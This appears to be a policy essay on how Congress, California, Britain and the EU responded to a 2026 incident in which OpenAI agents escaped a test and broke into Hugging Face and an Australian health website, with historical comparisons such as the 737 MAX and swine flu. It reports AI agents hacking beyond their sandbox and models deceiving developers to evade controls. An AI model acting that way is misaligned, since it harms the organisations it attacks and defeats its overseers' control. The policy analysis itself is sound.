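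A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, a day after its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, announced a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design. Hawley had invited Sam Altman, who declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told senators that some hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard written for human defendants. Prosecutors might therefore struggle to use those laws when an agent breaks in and no employee meant it to.

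Two other bills followed the Hugging Face incident. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited it when they announced their Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the government's standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, only two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, so they may have already drafted much of it.

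More incidents came to light while legislation was pending. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill in late September to ban "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development. A day later, Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government health website in June, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

### After the midterms

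The November 3 elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, starting in January. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* puts the share at 65 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans.

This may not be a clear mandate, because the question combined two subjects. Voters also backed restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures, so many of them may have been thinking more about electricity bills and noise than about escaped agents. Congress has moved faster on data centres. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from some of the cost of powering them.

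Democrats can now set the agenda, but President Trump, who has called warnings of AI catastrophe a "hoax", can veto any bill they pass. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The new majority's first argument has again been about committees. Senator John Hickenlooper, who said there was "a perception that we haven't done anything", proposed a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, supported a joint committee of both chambers. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, told the Associated Press that moving the subject elsewhere "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming Democratic House chairs were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Obernolte had met the same objection 21 months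 earlier. Schumer won the leadership race on December 1 without saying whether he supported a new committee.

A new committee might cause delay, since it would need members, staff and rules before it could produce a bill. The existing committees could act without one. Schumer's office has promised comprehensive legislation and says the incoming chairs are already working on an agenda. Members have also announced many investigations, which Hendrix and Jackson are collecting in a public tracker (*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). With subpoenas, these members will be able to demand records that OpenAI was free to withhold from a minority in August.

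Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends on January 3. Sanders has said he will reintroduce his, and the other sponsors will have to do the same.

### The White House and the agencies

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the federal government test their models before release in August 2024, nearly two years before the break-in. Hawley described the current arrangement as informal and wanted to "put a little more process around it". According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, the federal testing centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

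On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace earlier that month, and Johnson had announced the meeting in response to the wider alarm, so the break-in was only part of the background. At the hearing the next day, Democratic senator Andy Kim said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments that might be "empty declarations".

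The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has stronger tools because it can compel companies to hand over documents. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. Ohm told senators that the existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices could support a case over AI agents. If so, the FTC could impose some accountability without a new law, but only after the damage had occurred.

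### How California stopped waiting

California is the best example of a government that asked for more evidence, got it and then acted. In August 2024 its legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and exposed them to lawsuits if they caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of how people used them. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

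Newsom also asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to work out a better approach. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers, and that companies report incidents. These measures produce evidence as well as responding to it, so the state could adopt them while experts still disagreed about the danger.

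Wiener had meanwhile introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and expanded it to follow the report's advice. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for OpenAI.

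The wait ended partly because particular people had a defined question to answer and Wiener had a bill ready for their answer. But the experts' evidence may have mattered less than the bargaining. SB 53 dropped the provisions that companies had fought hardest, and Anthropic endorsed it. California waited a year and got a weaker law, but it did get one, while Congress passed none.

Illinois and New York had also enacted AI laws before July. Illinois's governor signed its law before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the law cannot have been a reaction to the incident. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and most of it takes effect in January 2027.

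The two bills that Newsom signed in September 2026 are harder to classify. California legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, which suggests that these too were under way before the break-in. But legislators can rewrite a bill until the last days of the session, so the break-in may have changed the text or won some extra votes.

### Britain's missing bill

The British government has promised a law on frontier AI since July 2024. Keir Starmer's new Labour government said in its first King's Speech, the yearly list of planned laws, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models. Fast Company's *The new UK Prime Minister hints at how AI will be regulated* noted at the time that the government had not proposed a specific law. Companies had already agreed to let the government test their models before release, and the bill would mainly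 have made that promise binding.

In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* reports that neither a draft bill expected by the end of 2024 nor a consultation the government had trailed for late 2025 appeared. In October 2025 Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* still described the bill as "forthcoming". The King's Speech of May 2026 left it out, an omission that Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) called conspicuous.

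Britain may have delayed the bill to stay on good terms with the United States. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that unnamed Labour sources told The Guardian in February 2025 that ministers were holding it back to please the Trump administration. Anonymous sources are weak evidence, but the former Cabinet minister Darren Jones gave a similar explanation openly. In Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, he says Britain wants to stay in step with the United States partly because its AI Security Institute gets special access to American models. The institute could lose that free access if a law were badly received. This is a serious reason to be careful, but more evidence about AI would not remove it.

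Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on July 20, 2026, the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. He dissolved the technology department that had been in charge of the bill but brought the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, into the Cabinet, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported. Narayan's language then became firmer but no more specific. In comments carried in IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, he told Reuters in August that ministers would consider binding rules if voluntary testing stopped giving enough protection, but he did not say how anyone would determine that it had.

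In October the UK's AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained no new powers, no timetable and no duties on developers.

The UK government did decide against a "kill switch" for AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. People can disagree with that decision, but it isn't an example of policy paralysis.

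In November a House of Commons committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator with power to pause dangerous training and testing. Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten gaps the committee found, including the lack of any duty to report incidents and near misses. The committee also warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

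On November 30, Burnham told another group of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. He hopes to sign it at a summit in November 2027, more than three years after the first promise of a law. 10 Downing Street's own account, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, doesn't mention a frontier AI bill.

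Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks a cyberattack and the institute's letter changed Burnham's mind. Hugging Face does not seem to have done so. The attack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, a few days earlier, and Burnham said its speed indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators have not established who was behind the attack on the department, so the first description of it could still be wrong.

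Britain has been much quicker to pay for defences. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, developing AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This funding is preparation, though it doesn't fit any of the five kinds in the table. A cybersecurity bill now before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Under the bill as it stands, if an AI agent broke into a British hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the agent's developer would not.

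### Europe's two timetables

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before the incidents of 2026. The act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

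A week earlier, an amending law had delayed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. These duties would also have started in August. Most will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay was therefore not a response to the break-in or to its critics.

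The delay weakens protection for job applicants but has little to do with agents that escape from a sandbox. Unlike Britain's delay, it has specific dates. A government that has moved a deadline once can move it again, but someone has to propose the change and defend it in public.

### Did officials cite the critics?

Few officials have publicly used fair criticism of the incidents, though one would expect them to if it were the main cause of delay. The nearest examples are Trump's "hoax" remark and Johnson's statement in September that the industry's fears about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Both men were rejecting predictions of extinction, and neither disputed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Johnson also cited competition with China. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, both Republicans, talked about China at the Senate hearing too, although its subject was AI agents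 that had hacked real organisations.

The fourth step in the cycle of waiting, in which officials ask for better evidence, has the least support in the record. The clearest request came from Newsom in 2024, but it concerned a bill rather than an incident, and he appointed people to provide the evidence. Narayan's promise to act if voluntary testing proves inadequate is closer to the pattern.

Some politicians have said they would act even if the critics are right. Jones thinks governments must step in whether or not the industry's warnings are genuine. In a Senate speech on December 2, Sanders accepted that AI might develop safely but said he would still rather take precautions, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Officials may repeat the critics' arguments in private, and a minister who has decided that the affair was hype does not have to say so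 publicly.

### Where the inaction is real

Britain's frontier AI bill is the clearest case of paralysis. A workable measure existed, because the companies were already submitting their models for testing. Ministers promised to make the testing compulsory, then neither did so nor said that they had changed their minds. Labour has a majority in the Commons, so no opposition party could block the bill. If the government had openly dropped it to protect access to American models, voters and Parliament could have judged that decision.

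In Washington, the proposed duty to report AI incidents comes closest to policy paralysis. It appears in Obernolte and Trahan's bill, in Trahan's revision and in a separate plan by Senator Maria Cantwell. It has not reached a vote, largely because the main bill would also settle what states may do. Congress could pass the reporting duty separately and keep debating state laws afterwards. Trump, by contrast, has considered federal limits on AI and decided against them, perhaps mistakenly.

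The laws that governments did pass also have a gap. The July break-in happened during a test, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The EU's law generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. California's law requires developers to plan for risks from models they use internally, but it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it is debatable whether the agents' conduct met that standard. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the incident to either regulator, even though it led politicians on three continents to call for new rules.

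## What became of early warnings in other fields?

It is too early to know whether governments were wrong to do so little about the Hugging Face break-in, but we know how older warnings turned out. Officials usually had respectable reasons for what they did, but in some cases they waited and people died, and in others they acted quickly against a danger that never arrived.

### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

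On October 29, 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS had responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, learned of the software's role almost immediately. According to FlightGlobal, it issued an emergency directive on November 7 reminding pilots how to recover from this kind of failure, and completed an estimate of the remaining risk on December 3. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) later published the estimate. Even with the directive, the FAA expected more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during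 the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 planes if Boeing never changed the software.

The FAA let the plane keep flying. Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who later ran the agency, defended the decision to Congress by saying officials had believed the directive was enough. He also testified that they had not known the root cause of the crash, but later confirmed in writing that they had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told investigators that pilots are part of the system and that the agency relies on them. Boeing was also working on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019.

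A rough calculation shows why waiting could look reasonable. Fifteen crashes in 30 years among 4,800 planes is one crash per 9,600 plane-years of service. At that rate, with an average of about 400 planes in use until July, the chance of another crash before the fix was between 2 and 3 percent. But the Lion Air plane had crashed when the whole fleet had completed only about 170 plane-years. The FAA was in effect assuming that its reminder had made the plane more than fifty times safer. One crash isn't enough to estimate a rate reliably, but a gap that large should have made somebody check the assumption.

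Boeing assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly to the failure. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator, when FAA guidance allowed four, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. Boeing held the evidence that the regulator needed, as OpenAI did with its transcripts.

In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off". On March 10, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157 people. Regulators in ten countries, including China and Britain, had grounded the plane by March 12, but that evening the FAA still saw "no basis" for doing so. It grounded the plane the next day, after receiving satellite data and a piece of wreckage that matched the Lion Air pattern.

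Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which is harsh on nearly everyone, but the forecast of 15 crashes came from the FAA itself. The agency also had a date for ending its wait, unlike the managers who kept launching the space shuttle before the Challenger disaster. But it had no criteria for acting sooner, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes between the two crashes. Without grounding any planes, the FAA could have stopped those deliveries, shown airlines its estimate or required simulator training.

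### Pandemic exercises

In October 2016 about 950 people from the British government, health service and emergency services rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. Its organisers concluded that the country's plans could not cope with such a pandemic, and drew up 22 detailed lessons. The government had fully acted on only eight of them by the time COVID-19 arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in 2024 that officials had paused some of the work because they needed the staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

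The United States ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In its scenario, travellers brought a new flu virus from China, and 586,000 Americans died. Officials found that federal agencies did not know who was in charge and that states would struggle to get supplies. The real pandemic began a few months later, which left little time to act on these findings.

In these cases, ministers accepted the warning about a pandemic but gave other work priority, much as members of Congress did with AI in 2026. Nobody argued that a pandemic was unlikely or that the exercises had exaggerated the threat.

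Nobody knows how many of the more than 200,000 people in Britain who died of COVID-19 would have been saved by acting on the other 14 lessons. Cygnus was about flu, and its planners thought more about handling mass illness than about stopping the virus from spreading. Participants in a smaller exercise earlier in 2016, which used a coronavirus, had raised quarantine and contact tracing, which turned out to matter a great deal. In 2019, an international index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for a pandemic, but both went on to have high death rates, so having plans on paper was a poor measure of readiness.

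Governments lost more time once the virus was spreading. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) quotes the later verdict that "February 2020 was a lost month". The commentary attributes the delay partly to real uncertainty about how the virus spread and partly to a failure to see that a threshold had already been crossed.

### Tobacco

Unlike most of the people who delayed in the two cases above, the American tobacco companies were insincere. In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States found that people with lung cancer were much more likely than others to have smoked heavily. The companies' leaders met in New York in December 1953 to plan a response, and the next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They denied that anyone had proved cigarettes harmful and promised to pay for research into the question.

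The research organisation that the tobacco companies founded lasted until the late 1990s, and the companies never committed to a result that would settle whether smoking was harmful. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Five years later, an executive at one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. In 2014 the Surgeon General's office estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. The deception accounts for only some of those deaths, because many of those people would have smoked anyway.

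Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe companies in other industries that recruit respected scientists and media experts in advance, then send them to dispute any hazard linked to their products, whether or not the hazard is real.

The comparison between tobacco and AI is weak in one respect, because frontier developers often issue the warnings themselves, and many of the critics quoted in earlier sections distrust those companies. No evidence of a similar plot has emerged in the dispute over the Hugging Face break-in. The tobacco case still shows that a request for more research can be a way of never deciding. Officials can protect themselves by asking what result would change a critic's mind and who is paying the critic, though a paid critic may still have a good argument.

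### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Experts knew that a new strain often appears at the end of one flu season and spreads widely in the next. They also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

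Officials also worried about lead time. In the pandemic of 1957, which killed about 70,000 Americans, health workers had given only a quarter of the vaccine before the massive outbreaks began. When the government's vaccine advisers met in March 1976, most wanted to vaccinate the whole country as soon as possible. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control discussed this with a few members during a break, and they rejected it because distribution would take too long. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million, saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

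Others urged restraint. Ralph Nader's Health Research Group thought that everyone was being too alarmist, and two congressmen suspected that vaccine makers would get a windfall. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. A monkey study in the United States also suggested mild disease. Congress approved the money with little debate.

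About 40 million people had been vaccinated when doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By mid-December the government knew of 107 cases and six deaths, and it suspended the campaign. Government scientists later counted 532 cases among vaccinated people, 32 of them fatal. Some would have occurred anyway, and the scientists estimated that the vaccine caused slightly less than one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The swine flu pandemic never came. The government spent over $100 million on the campaign, and Hansen and Tickner estimated that the 4,100 lawsuits that followed cost about as much.

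They also think the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. A comparison of costs supports this view. The campaign cost about $225 million, including $24 million from states and cities. The flu pandemic of 1968, the milder of the previous two, had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the campaign was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 12 percent. Experts who had never seen a new strain fail to spread could reasonably have put the chance higher than that.

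The decision looks worse if we separate making the vaccine from injecting it. Making it took months, so that had to start early. But the government could have stored the vaccine until a second outbreak, and then nobody would have been paralysed by a vaccine that turned out not to be needed. If the flu had returned, vaccination would have started more slowly, and many more people could have died. The advisers never debated that choice openly in their meeting, which is one reason Hansen and Tickner want governments to make disagreement among experts public.

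### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared failures in banking, electricity and transport. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, about $100 billion of it in the United States. When the date came, very little went wrong. A hospital computer in Sheffield gave about 150 pregnant women wrong results for Down's syndrome risk, and the Pentagon couldn't use data from some spy satellites for several hours.

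People still disagree about what to conclude from Y2K. Programmers who did the repairs resent the suggestion that the danger was a hoax, because they found and fixed real faults. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in a 2005 article that much of the spending was unnecessary. Italy, Russia and other countries had done much less and also had few serious failures. The usual reply is that these countries depended less on computers and could use repairs that others had already paid for. That may partly explain why they had so few failures, but not why so many small firms that had done nothing also had little trouble.

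Both sides are probably partly right. Some faults were dangerous enough to fix in advance, and many others could have waited until they caused a nuisance. To find out how much of the spending was worthwhile, someone would have had to leave a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired.

Unlike AI, the year-2000 problem had a deadline that everybody knew, so no politician could gain by asking for another year, and the argument about whether to prepare ended by itself.

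### How often are warnings false?

A few missed and false alarms can't show how often early warnings turn out to be right. The best-known attempt to count them is Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The agency's first volume on this subject, from 2001, contained only cases in which people ignored a warning about a real danger. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but found none suitable.

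For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists had since become highly confident that the risk was absent. Counting the cases in their list gives these totals.

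| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists still disagreed or lacked evidence | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had acted on the warning | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

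The other three false alarms were the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease that American officials wrongly expected to ruin a second harvest. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that the fear of them is misplaced.

Hansen and Tickner's evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. They don't count the MMR scare, which frightened parents away from a safe vaccine, as a false alarm, because governments kept recommending the vaccine. They also require high confidence before calling an alarm false, which makes false alarms very hard to confirm. They mention that the international agency that assesses causes of cancer had classed only one substance as "probably not" carcinogenic. Setting aside the 24 cases they excluded for other reasons leaves 64. Four of those, or 6 percent, were false alarms by their standard, but the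 share would be 56 percent if all the undecided cases proved false. Later evidence suggests that some of them were false alarms. For example, a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

The sample is a bigger problem. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books, several by campaigners against regulation. Such writers include famous cases that annoy them, whether or not the danger was real, which is how acid rain and the ozone hole got onto the list. They leave out minor warnings that officials investigated, found baseless and forgot. The agency's first volume chose its cases in the opposite way, by looking for disasters that someone had foreseen. Combining the two collections would not produce a fair sample, because both favor warnings that people still remember.

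A fair test of how often early warnings prove right would start with every warning that reached a particular ministry in, say, 1990, including the dull ones, and follow each for thirty years. Nobody appears to have done this across different kinds of risk. Until someone does, we can't use the 737 MAX or swine flu to estimate how likely the next AI warning is to be right.

Hansen and Tickner's review found that the harm from false alarms was mostly economic, that regulators can quickly catch a mistake, and that the research false alarms prompt is often valuable. The swine flu campaign, for example, led to a national system for tracking disease. But their account of food irradiation counts against the claim about speed, because US regulators approved no new uses for about twenty years after safety concerns arose in the late 1960s. Regulators may therefore need a date for reviewing a precaution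 as well as a deadline for ending a wait.

### Would a warning shot change anything?

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares, posting as So8res, used COVID-19 to argue that people should not count on a frightening AI incident to make governments act. He thought that governments should at least have banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, after a pandemic that had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. Such research could cause the next pandemic whether or not it caused COVID-19, and it had few defenders and little money behind it. AI has huge companies behind it, and the argument that it could be catastrophic is more abstract. If campaigners could do "approximately nothing" about the easier problem, Soares saw little reason to expect success with the harder one.

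Governments have done a bit more since he wrote. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and the same month the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic treaty. The treaty took more than three years to negotiate, has no means of enforcement and doesn't include the United States. These steps are better than nothing, but a response this slow would come far too late if a second and worse AI incident were a year away.

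Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to So8res that COVID-19 is only one example. He argued that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, so he still saw perhaps a 10 percent chance that governments would handle AI sensibly. He asked for the best counterexamples and suggested the year-2000 problem and the ban on biological weapons. Other readers added chemical weapons, the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the phase-out of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

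Another participant, Kaj Sotala, recalled the philosopher Anders Sandberg's summary of such cases, that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons had become less useful to armies, and industry had found substitutes for CFCs. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Many governments would like to have them, but both superpowers wanted to stop others from getting them. If this pattern holds, a ban on advanced AI would be very hard to achieve. A duty to report escaped agents should be much easier, because no company makes money from hiding them.

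Two AI safety researchers in the same discussion, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, disagreed with Soares about where a warning shot would have the most effect. They expected it to work mainly by changing what AI companies do. The events of 2026 partly support their view, since OpenAI paused some training and improved its monitoring after the break-in, while Congress passed nothing. But a company can reverse such changes at any time.

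AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) adds cases that Kokotajlo's side could use. In its list of past alarms, the amount of harm is a poor predictor of the response. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did too little damage to measure, yet it strengthened rules that were already getting tighter. In the early 1970s, Americans learned that doctors had left hundreds of black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, with untreated syphilis, and Congress passed a law on medical research two years later. COVID-19 did by far the most damage of any event on the list but, at the time of writing, had led to no significant change in the rules for virus research.

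Some alarms on the list also led to policy on a different subject. AI Impacts connects Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops to mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep, neither of which had much to do with crops. Its researchers did not check every case closely, and again they chose events that people remember. The examples show that governments sometimes respond to small warnings, but not how often.

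### When leaders are in danger themselves

Some campaigners think that comparisons with past disasters are too gloomy because politicians could usually survive those disasters. A politician can wait for an oil spill and deal with the anger afterwards. If advanced AI could kill everyone, politicians who understood this might act before any catastrophe to protect themselves and their families, as they would against a hostile army. Supporters of this view cite nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments understood before anyone had exploded one.

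The nuclear example is mixed, because governments that understood the danger still raced to build the bomb. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The GW Regulatory Studies Center recounts that the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb by 1949, and that effective treaties came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Leaders on both sides knew that a nuclear war could kill them, but they were more afraid of being the only side without the bomb. Leaders who fear AI could reason the same way about China or the United States.

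COVID-19 was also a small test of whether personal danger makes leaders prepare better. The disease put Boris Johnson in intensive care and Donald Trump in hospital, but neither man's government went on to prepare especially well. This is weak evidence, because the main decisions about preparation were already late when they fell ill.

The argument also requires politicians to believe the danger is real. Trump calls it a hoax, so he has no selfish reason to act. The argument is most plausible for leaders such as Andy Burnham, who already take the warnings seriously. We should expect them to spend money and political capital quickly, and we will be able to check whether they do.

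### What turns a crisis into an international agreement

Comparisons of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggest five conditions that help a crisis produce a treaty:

1. An international body with the right experts and the trust of rival countries already exists.
2. Everyone can see what caused the harm.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The main governments all have something to gain from cooperating.
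5. A workable solution is available.

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, fallout reached much of Europe, and Swedish engineers detected it before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Within five months, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already included both superpowers, had two treaties ready for signature, one requiring countries to warn their neighbours of a nuclear accident and the other setting out how countries would help one another. Three Mile Island produced no treaty because its effects stayed in Pennsylvania. COVID-19 met the third condition more fully than any of the others, but governments disputed how it had started and competed for vaccines.

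Chemists had warned about CFCs since 1974, and countries adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, although AI Impacts lists the convention as a result of that discovery. The discovery added urgency to talks that were already under way, and the Montreal Protocol, which unlike the convention limited CFCs, followed in 1987. By then the largest manufacturer, DuPont, expected to profit from substitutes.

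The Hugging Face break-in met the second condition reasonably well once OpenAI had published its report, and the discovery that one of OpenAI's agents had hacked an Australian government website met the third. California and the European Union already have reporting duties that other countries could copy, so a modest solution is available. But governments have no equivalent of the atomic energy agency for AI, and Washington and Beijing both think they could gain by staying ahead. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact could partly fill this gap if it creates a permanent body, even one that at first only collects incident reports.

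Like Kingdon's theory of policy windows, these conditions are a reasonable checklist but a poor forecasting tool. Anyone who derives five conditions from four cases can make them fit. The 2011 Fukushima disaster offers a partial test, since it received the same severity rating as Chernobyl and the International Atomic Energy Agency was still in place to respond. The disaster led only to a voluntary plan. That outcome fits the conditions if we say that the harm stayed mostly in Japan, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the most useful treaties already existed.

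## When is waiting the right choice?

In early 2025, astronomers estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. No government started building a spacecraft to deflect it. Astronomers kept measuring its path, and within weeks they had all but ruled out an impact. Waiting was right because the extra observations cost little, were bound to improve the estimate, and came years before any possible impact.

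In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the asteroid as an example of a risk that research may show to be zero. They say the same of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing goals its makers never intended. If AI is like the asteroid, a government could save itself a lot of trouble by waiting.

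### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting has a value of its own when acting now can't be undone and the decision-maker may learn something useful later. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this for decisions about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or leave it alone for ten years. If it waits, it can still build the dam after learning how much people value the valley, but if it builds now, it can't bring the valley back should people turn out to have treasured it.

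Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo, and there is a chance to learn more. Dixit and Pindyck made a similar argument about business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm may be right to postpone building a factory that looks profitable, because in a year it will know whether the price of its product has collapsed. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how the two ideas relate.

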